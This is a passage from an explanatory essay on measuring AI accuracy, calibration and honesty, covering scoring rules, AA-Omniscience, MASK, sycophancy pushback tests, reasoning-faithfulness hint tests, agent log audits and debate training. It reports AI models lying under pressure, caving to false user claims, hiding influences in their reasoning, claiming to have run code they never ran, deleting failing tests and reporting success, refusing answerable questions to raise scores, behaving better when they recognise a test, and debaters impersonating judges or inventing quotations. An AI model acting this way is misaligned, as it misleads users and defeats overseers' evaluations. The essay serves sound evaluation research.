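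A developer should therefore run the same questions without the rubric and score them at a penalty that suits the product. If a model scores much better with the rubric than without, it can control its guessing but doesn't do so by default. The developer then has to choose the default penalty. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, offers little help because it ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one but doesn't specify by how much.

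The penalty should depend on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the capacity of a lift, where an overestimate is much worse than an underestimate. A test can set a different L for each type of question, such as 1 for film trivia and 19 for drug doses, where 19 corresponds to a threshold of 95 per cent. Someone still has to judge how harmful a wrong answer would be, but specifying L records that judgement.

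Large penalties also make scores less precise and more sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 50 wrong and abstains on 350 averages 0.55 points per question at L = 1, with a standard error of about 0.02. At L = 9 it averages 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.07, because each wrong answer now subtracts nine points. Matching the precision of the L = 1 score would take about 13 times as many questions. If mistakes in the key cause 12 of the 600 right answers to be marked wrong, the score drops from 0.55 to 0.53 at L = 1, but from 0.15 to 0.03 at L = 9.

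### Asking for a probability instead

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence was below the threshold. At L = 1, a model gives the same answer whether it is 55 or 99 per cent sure, although a pharmacist might act on it only at 99. If the model states a probability, readers can apply their own thresholds, and nobody has to guess the stakes in advance.

The scoring rule must give a model its best expected score for stating the probability it actually believes, and an intuitive rule can fail to do this. Suppose a tester awards q points if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong, where q is the confidence the model stated. A model that is 70 per cent sure can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points if it says so, but 0.70 if it claims certainty.

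A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. With y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the Brier score is (q − y)², and lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

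The model can change the last term only by learning more, but it can make the other term zero by stating q = p. The logarithmic score is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and here higher is better. Its expected value is also best at q = p, and stating any other q lowers it by the KL divergence between the true and stated probabilities.

These are the expected scores for a model that is really 70 per cent sure.

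| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | −1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a wrong answer stated with 100 per cent confidence, so one such answer makes the average for an entire test infinite. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so it is safer where a few extreme values could dominate the average. Pretraining already applies the logarithmic score to each next-token prediction, and Kalai and colleagues cite this as the reason pretrained models tend to be well calibrated.

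Proper scores also reward a model for assigning more confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which measuring calibration alone does not. The calibrated model from earlier, which assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer, has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that assigns 90 per cent to 50 answers and gets 45 right, and 30 per cent to another 50 and gets 15 right, is just as accurate and as well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.15.

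There is a trap if the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. A model that can think of nothing better than an even chance expects a Brier score of 0.25. It could instead give an answer that it knows is false, say "0 per cent", and get a perfect 0. The tester can close this loophole by also giving credit for right answers, for example with the score

½y + ½(1 − (q − y)²).

A model that reports its true confidence then has an expected score of (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, so it does best by giving the answer it rates most likely. A tester would get the same formula by averaging open-rubric scores over every threshold t from 0 to 1, with each abstention scoring t, if the model answered whenever its stated confidence exceeded the threshold. One question with a stated probability can therefore replace a series of questions at different penalties. This assumes the model would answer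 or abstain according to the probability it states, which the tester can check by testing it at a few of the penalties.

Abstention is still necessary when a model reports probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that some readers disregard a low-confidence warning, and for them it may be better to withhold the answer. A single probability also suits a one-line answer much better than a page of advice with thirty separate claims.

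### Refusing everything

A score that penalises wrong answers can be exploited in its own ways, and AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to look for them because developers of many models compete on it. The benchmark was introduced for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1, and refusals count as zero.

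When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 was the most accurate model. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score, at only 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed GPT-6 Astra leading with 44. It isn't possible to tell from the main score alone how much of the improvement came from models learning more facts and how much came from their getting better at declining to answer.

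Some small models earn good scores almost entirely by declining to answer. The billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B scored −1, while others of its size scored between −70 and −89. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it did so by refusing the vast majority of questions, which the company called the more honest posture. In September it also had the lowest hallucination rate of any model listed, at 1 per cent.

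A model that knows very little should decline most questions, so this may be good behaviour. But a model that refused every question, even those it could answer, would score higher, at 0. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the same family, attempted 29 per cent of the questions and got 8 per cent of the total right, for a score of −12. It was right on little more than a quarter of its attempts, far below the 50 per cent threshold, and would have scored 12 points higher by answering nothing.

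A tester can use an open rubric with no penalty to distinguish justified refusals from blanket ones, by asking the declined questions again, telling the model to guess and counting the right answers. GPT-5-mini got fewer than one in ten right. A model that got 60 per cent right would have been refusing far too often for L = 1. The tester still would not know whether that model had doubted its answers or concealed what it knew, and would need a separate measurement of honesty to find out.

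### Hedging without risk

A model can exploit a lenient grader by hedging vaguely. If it answers "possibly 1847, though I can't be sure", the grader might mark the answer as right if the year is 1847 and as an abstention if it isn't. If p is the chance that the guess is right and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, the hedged answer scores p on average, while a plain answer scores p − L(1 − p) and an abstention scores 0. The model therefore does best by hedging every guess, however large the penalty, and readers get as many false dates as before, each with a disclaimer.

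The grader can prevent this by treating any answer that names a year as an attempt and deducting the full L if the year is wrong. That rule is harsh on a model that honestly reports a weak guess, so the tester could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number and use a proper scoring rule. The tester should also decide, before seeing any results, how to grade answers such as "1847 or 1852" and "in the nineteenth century". AA-Omniscience grades partial answers separately, but its hallucination rate treats them like refusals, so a model can lower the rate by replacing a specific wrong answer with an incomplete one.

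### Choosing the denominator

The same counts can produce very different "hallucination rates". This table takes models A and B from the earlier example and adds two more.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions answered | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 0 | 45% | 45% | 100% |
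| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8% | 8% | 80% |
| D | 10 | 20 | 70 | 20% | 67% | 22% |

A user who wants to know how often the model will say something false needs wrong answers as a share of all questions. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs them as a share of questions answered. The last column measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. By that measure C looks nearly four times as bad as D, although D's users would see more than twice as many false answers.

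Artificial Analysis calls the figure in the last column the hallucination rate. A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, because the rate is calculated only from the questions it did not get right. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of 3,000 questions whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. The model got 68 per cent right and its main score was 46, so it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is 22 of the 32 per cent it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent.

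Gemini 4 Carbon had the best main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. So Fable 5.1 scores higher only if L is below about a half. At L = 3, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but it was not among the top three on the main score, so it can have got no more than about 48 per cent right. A buyer who knew only which model was the "most accurate" or had the "lowest hallucination rate" could easily pick the wrong one.

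Combining such rates can create odd incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes AA-Omniscience in the company's overall ranking of models, with accuracy counting for 10 per cent of the total and 1 minus the hallucination rate for 5 per cent. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and so earn the full 5 points for that component.

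A model with results like Fable 5.1's, with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 refusals, earns 6.8 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 1.56 for not hallucinating, or 8.36 in total. If it then learns the answer to one question it used to decline, its accuracy score rises to 6.9. But its 22 errors are now a larger share of the 31 questions it still doesn't get right, so its hallucination score falls to 1.45 and its total to 8.35. The loss is tiny, but a model should never lose points for correctly answering a question it used to decline. With a single error penalty, it would have gained a full point.

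Developers can avoid most disputes over denominators by publishing their counts of right, wrong, partial and declined answers. Anyone can then calculate a score using the penalty for wrong answers that fits their use. The counts still depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models had mastered, so its error rates apply to difficult questions and don't show how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

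## Measure honesty separately from accuracy

Counts of right, wrong and declined answers don't show whether a model said what it internally treats as true.

Suppose model X has the right answer to 80 of 100 questions and always reports the answer it has. Model Y has the right answer to 95, but gives a false answer to 15 of those because the user seems to want it. Both score 80 per cent for accuracy. If Y's developer teaches it the five answers it lacks, Y overtakes X with 85 per cent but still misreports 15 answers.

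Better information, such as newer data or a search tool, would help X but would not fix Y's misreports. An accuracy score can even reward a misreport, like the earlier reply "Yes, Astana". Measuring honesty requires observing, for each question, both what the model treats as true and what it says when it has a reason to say something else.

### How MASK looks for lies

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues gets both observations from the model's text, so it works on models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. For each example, a person first wrote a pressure prompt, which sets up a situation where the truth is inconvenient. In an invented case, the prompt might ask the model to write press releases for a lobby group that claims poverty has almost vanished. The researchers then had a language model turn the prompt into a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty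 rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4), and write neutral questions about it. The test runs as follows.

1. The tester sends the pressure prompt and records what the model states.
2. With an ordinary system prompt and no pressure, the tester asks about the poverty rate three times. Yes-or-no propositions also get two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief on the matter.
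3. A second language model reads each reply and translates it into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5 per cent". A vague reply like "some people say" gets no value, and under pressure it counts as evasion.
4. A program compares the values. A statement that contradicts the model's belief is a lie, whatever the truth is, and a belief that contradicts the truth is an inaccuracy.

"Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. This definition avoids the dispute over whether language models believe anything in the human sense. However, it limits MASK to detecting lies that a model tells under pressure but not under neutral questioning, so a model that gave the same false answer in both cases would pass. MASK also does not measure lies of omission.

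To check the automated verdicts, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the final verdicts matched their labels in 86.4 per cent of cases. They also followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question that took the model out of its assigned role and asked whether it had been truthful. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time. About one verdict in seven is open to dispute, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

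Intent is harder to check. MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not test for it in each reply. Some prompts ask for disinformation outright, and others ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that complies doesn't deceive the person who asked, though it may mislead anyone who reads the result. MASK therefore partly measures how willing a model is to go along with a dishonest request.

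### Knowledge grew with scale and honesty did not

The researchers published 1,000 of the dataset's 1,500 examples and held back the other 500 to detect overfitting. They ran about 30 models. The table shows six of them, with the last column calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Model | Accurate beliefs | Explicitly honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Lies as a share of clear cases |
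|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 76.7% | 27.2% | 43.5% | 29.3% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |

Every model was explicitly honest in fewer than half of the examples. The newest models tested, GPT-4.5 Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from February 2025, so the scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging the models people use in late 2026.

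MASK's main honesty score is 100 per cent minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it as much as honest answers do. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scores highest in the study, at 86.9 per cent, because it usually has no stable belief to contradict. It lied in about half the cases where it had a clear belief and made a clear statement, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on that measure. Anyone quoting a MASK score should give the shares of honest answers, lies, and evasions or missing beliefs.

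The same feature complicates the finding on scale. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. Small models lack beliefs more often, which explains some of the negative correlation. It weakened when Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief, and it vanished under a stricter measure that counts a model as lying on an example if it lies in any of ten attempts. The evidence supports the claim that larger models were no more honest than smaller ones, but only weakly supports the claim that they were less honest.

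The stricter measure also catches occasional lies that a single attempt can miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 per cent of examples in one attempt, and on 42.1 per cent in at least one of ten attempts.

### Pushing back on a right answer

A simpler test is to ask the model questions with known answers, then have the user disagree with each correct answer and ask again. The score is the share of those correct answers that the model abandons.

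UNESCO and University College London used this method in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 summit in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the 15 models tested answered around 90 per cent of plain climate science questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing the right answers, and every model eventually accepted some false claims.

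Press accounts differ on how quickly models changed their answers. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report as finding that models pivoted "eight times out of 10" when a user first mildly disagreed. If models had abandoned eight in ten of all their correct answers, accuracy would have dropped by about 72 points. The drop was smaller, which fits IBTimes UK's reading that, of the answers that changed, eight in ten did so at the first mild objection.

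A journalist got different results in an informal trial for TechRadar's *I tried arguing with AI about climate change*. He put four climate questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, then objected with false claims, false credentials and an invented study. All three mostly kept to the science, but ChatGPT told him "You're partly right" and later apologised for defending its answers. Four questions are too few to tell us much about how often models give way, but the replies show how hard it is to score such answers.

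*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined responses to false claims in five languages, including English and Yoruba, and found that models buried their disagreement in affirming or indirect phrases. In its study with 300 crowdworkers, how a correction was structured and phrased was related to how well it changed people's beliefs. A scorer who marks such a reply as "held its ground" may miss that a reader came away thinking the claim was true. Scorers can also make the opposite mistake and penalize a reply for being kind. *FIGS* (2026) points out that earlier tests do not separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim.

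Reducing even clear replies to one number can mislead. Suppose a model gets 100 of 200 two-option questions right, then changes 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones under pushback. Another model with the same starting score changes 5 right answers and 55 wrong ones. Both have changed 30 per cent of their answers, but the first still has 100 right answers and the second now has 150.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how much such rates depend on the tester's choices, using 11 frontier models and about 760,000 replayed conversations. They reran each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the changes that still occurred. On 240 moral questions, some objections asserted the opposite verdict and others only challenged the model's answer. The model rankings from the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01.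 A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5-mini switch 38.1 points more often than the control, while a hedged challenge added only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge (21.7 points) than to the opinion (13.1).

The choice of questions matters as much. The opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its answers had been close to evenly split. These questions had no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang measured how far the answers moved, not whether they were wrong. On arithmetic, where they could check the answers, one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work.

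A pushback test should therefore use several wordings and a control, and count abandoned right answers separately from corrected wrong ones. Even then, it shows only that the answer changed, and the model may have honestly revised its view. To check whether the model misreported its view, the tester can use the follow-up from MASK and ask again without the pressure. If the model returns to its first answer, it probably still believed that answer when it changed it.

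### Whether the reasoning mentions the hint

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users and developers read it as an explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which those written steps match the process that produced the answer. To test it, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another option, perhaps a user's opinion or an answer key left in the metadata. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

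Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, on average Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, their stated reasoning justified the answer in other ways. Readers who trusted that reasoning would have been wrong about why the model chose its answer, even when the answer was correct.

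Results vary with the hint and the questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the study used only one question set and hints that stated a user's opinion. Another method needs no hint. The tester asks whether one river is longer than another, then asks again with the rivers swapped. A model that answers "yes" both times, with a different argument each time, has probably fitted the argument to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists such contradictions among the usual signs of unfaithfulness, and found that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely so.

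The hint test covers only influences that testers thought to plant. Mentioning a hint is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could name every feature of the prompt whether or not it had used them. *Lie to Me* cites work on a related failure, in which a model's reasoning appears faithful but omits key factors, leaving anyone who monitors it with little useful information. Testers also have to decide whether to count the reasoning, the answer or both, because a model may mention using a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, which is the only part many users see.

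### Checking an agent's report against its log

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, usually ends by summarizing what it did. The software that runs the agent can log every command and its output, so a tester can check the summary without inferring what the agent believes. The tester splits the summary into separate claims, such as "I ran the test suite" and "all 42 tests passed", and looks for the matching log entries.

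Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code in conversations where it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned the claim, o3 invented further details to defend it, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

An auditor has to check whether an agent's summary leaves out events the user would want to know about, as well as whether its claims match the log. Suppose an agent's tests fail four times, and it then deletes the failing test and reports that all tests pass. The log supports that claim, but the user would want to know about the deletion. If 19 of an agent's 20 claims match the log but it discloses only one of five important failures, its claims are 95 per cent supported and its disclosure rate is 20 per cent. People or a second model must judge which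 events are important, and the disclosure rate depends heavily on that judgement.

An agent's report can differ from its log without the agent lying. In a long task, the text available to the model may no longer include the early steps, so it may be guessing at what it did. Log audits are therefore a good measure of whether a report is reliable, but a weaker measure of honesty. The agent must also be unable to edit the log, since it could otherwise change the log to match any report.

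### TruthfulQA without the questions

Before trusting any of these scores, a developer should check whether a model can earn them without having the quality they are meant to measure. The standard warning is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions written to catch models that repeat popular misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

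The original test asked for free-form answers, but many developers adopted a multiple-choice version because it was cheaper to score. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, explains a flaw in that version. They had written many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another, to help graders recognise different wordings. In a multiple-choice question, a model can rule out paraphrased options without knowing the answer. If one option says a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer.

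On 256 of these questions, always picking the odd one out would have scored 73 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 22, and GPT-4 scored 60 on its release. A simple program got two thirds right without seeing the questions, by looking for redundant and odd options. This doesn't prove that models used such tricks, and the creators' own analysis suggested that they mostly didn't when given no worked examples. But if they had, no one could have told from the score alone.

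The creators replaced the test in January 2025 with a version that offers two options, so neither can be the odd one out. The wording can still give away the answer. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25 per cent of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. In a pool with equal numbers of each, an answer that opens with one would be true about four times in five. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented answers, had a similar flaw. In its question-answering part, a rule that labelled every answer longer than 27 characters as invented was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3.5.

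Running a test with the questions removed takes almost no effort. If the score stays well above chance, the answers contain cues, and a model trained on them will eventually learn those cues.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A test free of such cues may still measure general ability instead of the trait it was designed to measure. *Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the MASK researchers, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with general ability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

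Scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a correlation of about 0.81 with general ability, so differences in ability account for roughly two thirds of the variation in scores. A new model that gains ten points may know more without being more honest. Ren and colleagues give a 2023 example of honesty being confused with accuracy, in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provided accurate and factual information.

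Accuracy should rise with knowledge, so a high correlation is expected in a test of accuracy. It becomes a problem when a developer cites that test as evidence of honesty. The solution is to compare models of similar ability. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same accuracy on MASK (72.1 and 71.6 per cent), but Llama lied on 28 per cent of examples and DeepSeek on 53.5 per cent. General knowledge can't explain that difference. Both were explicitly honest about 21 per cent of the time, so Llama lied less because it more often evaded or had no consistent belief.

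### When the model recognises the test

All the instruments described so far rely on a model behaving the same under test as in use. If it can tell the two apart, its score describes only its behaviour under test. Suppose a model lies in 2 per cent of the conversations it classifies as tests and 20 per cent of all others. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of test conversations, its measured rate of lying is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per cent. If it also misclassifies 5 per cent of ordinary conversations as tests, it lies in 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, more than three times the measured rate.

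A test can also understate a model's honesty, because a model that mistakes a scenario for a game may say false things it would never tell a real user. Ren and colleagues tried to limit this by rejecting silly premises and placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which make a prompt look like an exercise.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that this concern applies in practice. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model said that it seemed to be in a test. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. Apparently, the model had behaved well in some cases partly because it thought it was being tested.

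Adding more examples doesn't correct this error, because it affects every example of the same kind. Prompts taken from real use, with the user's permission, are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. Log audits also have this advantage, because a developer can run them on work agents are already doing.

### Choosing an instrument

The table includes the answer key and proper scoring rule described earlier because a developer also needs them. Lie detectors and confessions use other evidence, and using them in training creates separate problems.

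| Property | Instrument | What it misses | Cheapest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Questions with an answer key | Whether the model treats its own answers as true | Memorise public questions, or learn cues in the wording of the options |
| Honesty | MASK | Omissions, and falsehoods the model also tells under neutral questioning | Evade whenever a prompt applies pressure |
| Honesty | Pushback test with a control | Whether the belief changed along with the answer | Never change an answer, even a wrong one |
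| Calibration | Proper scoring rule on stated probabilities | Whether the stated probability matches the model's internal one | Decline hard questions, if declining costs nothing |
| Transparency | Hint test | Influences that nobody planted | Mention everything in the prompt, used or not |
| Transparency | Audit of an agent's report against its log | Reasons and doubts that leave no trace in the log | Write a short, vague report with little in it to check |

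## Judge truth when there is no answer key

An accuracy score requires known right answers, which many questions don't have. Economists disagree about what a tariff will do to wages, few readers can tell whether a legal argument holds, and no one can yet check a prediction about house prices in 2035. To reward true answers to such questions, developers usually rely on a person or another model to judge whether an answer seems right. An answer can persuade the judge without being true, so training on these verdicts has the same problem as training on approval ratings.

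### Five ways to get a signal

| Source of the signal | Cost | Delay | Cheapest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | High | Days or weeks | Put errors where a busy expert won't look |
| Checking claims against sources | Low once automated | Minutes | Quote accurately but selectively |
| Forecasts that resolve later | Low per question | Days to decades | Find or memorise the outcome |
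| Debate between two models | Extra computing, plus the judge's time | Minutes with a model as judge | Exploit the judge's biases |
| Scoring answers against one another | Extra computing | Hours | Agree with the other models, right or wrong |

Expert review is the most direct way to judge truth without an answer key, but experts are scarce. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid ordinary people $4.50 for a 15-minute task that ended in one verdict. At that rate, 100,000 verdicts would cost $450,000, and specialists charge more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that developers typically collect human labels before training starts. As the model changes, its answers look less and less like the ones the experts saw.

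Software can check whether a quotation appears in its source, but this doesn't show that the quotation is representative. A model can copy a sentence from a drug trial word for word and leave out the paragraph on side effects. The check also doesn't work for claims that no source covers.

### Forecasts that resolve later

Developers can grade a model's answers to some questions about the future by waiting for the outcome. The model states a probability, and a proper scoring rule calculates a reward from that probability and the outcome. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model make four forecasts of each event, applied the logarithmic score once the outcome was known, and reinforced the forecasts that scored above the average of the four. They kept stated probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent to prevent infinite penalties.

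This kind of training seems to help. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites improvements of 5 to 10 per cent in the Brier score. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small model learned to search the web for evidence on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent. It narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 on a Brier-type score, 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better), but the test had only 265 questions. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, chance alone would produce gaps of about 0.006, which is larger than the 0.002 between them.

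The main way to cheat at forecasting is to find out what happened. If the event is already over, the outcome may be in the model's training text or easy to find online. *Do Your Own Research* filtered out pages published after each question's cutoff date. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead trained on questions that were still open, including many its researchers wrote to resolve within three to seven days. Nobody could look up those answers, but skill at forecasting a week ahead may not carry over to forecasting a decade ahead.

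A single outcome is also a noisy reward. A well-reasoned forecast of 80 per cent will miss one time in five, and the reward then penalises good reasoning. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may learn to produce reasoning that justifies whatever happened. Training on the same resolved questions many times can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, probably because the model memorises the outcomes. *Do Your Own Research* used each question only once.

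### Two debaters and a judge who can't read the story

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. Two models argue for different answers, and the judge picks a winner. The researchers assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, in three rounds of up to 150 words each. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked exact quotations as verified. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the two answers, which was wrong half the time.

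| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the story get about 89 per cent or more of such questions right, so debate brought the human judges close to that level.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. They used best-of-n sampling, with another model picking the argument most likely to convince the judge, or had the debater revise its argument after criticism. The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but more persuasive consultants, who argued alone, made the judges less accurate.

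The scoring that Khan and colleagues used helps explain the difference. They rated debaters on the Elo scale from chess, on which the debater with the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)),

where g is the number of rating points by which it outranks its opponent. If selection adds 100 points to both debaters, g stays the same and so does the judge's accuracy. Only persuasiveness that helps one side more than the other matters. A gap of 100 points gives the judge 64 per cent accuracy and a gap of 200 gives 76 per cent. In the experiment, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew as debaters became more persuasive overall.

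When a lone consultant becomes more persuasive, no opponent offsets the gain. Suppose half the consultant's answers are right, and a judge accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 70 per cent of the time. If a more persuasive consultant raises the acceptance rates to 90 and 65 per cent, accuracy falls to 62.5 per cent. If the consultant always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50 per cent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points the same way, as models persuaded unsure people of truths and falsehoods equally well.

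In a debate, the opponent is meant to supply what the other speaker left out. Human judges who went wrong with a consultant had usually failed to get the key quotations out of a model defending the wrong answer. Judges' mistakes in debates usually happened because the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

### Training debaters, and taking away the story

The result has held up in some later work. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debating instructions over 15 generations, keeping those that won, and judges again became more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) changed the debaters' weights instead of their instructions. The trained debater beat its earlier version 82.5 per cent of the time, and the judge's accuracy improved. But the judge appeared to make little use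 of rebuttals, and it did better with separate arguments from two consultants than with an argument from only one, so part of the benefit may come just from reading both cases.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran full reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model with fixed weights judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward r was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. The researchers had an answer key but did not use it to calculate the debate rewards.

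With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent. Adding the critic raised the peak to 74.7 per cent, and training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent. The critic's two-point gain is small, but more importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the solver's reward kept rising. This stability is useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

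The solver that faced no critic learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90 per cent of cases by the time training was 30 per cent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The critic did not become honest either. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. Late in training, it rarely confirmed correct solutions even when instructed to, because winning earned it more reward. When the judge was weakened, it invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce critics that exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

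They also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in ordinary preference rating. The solver learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it had learned to exploit verdicts on single solutions. A second solution to compare evidently cannot replace an opponent that looks for mistakes.

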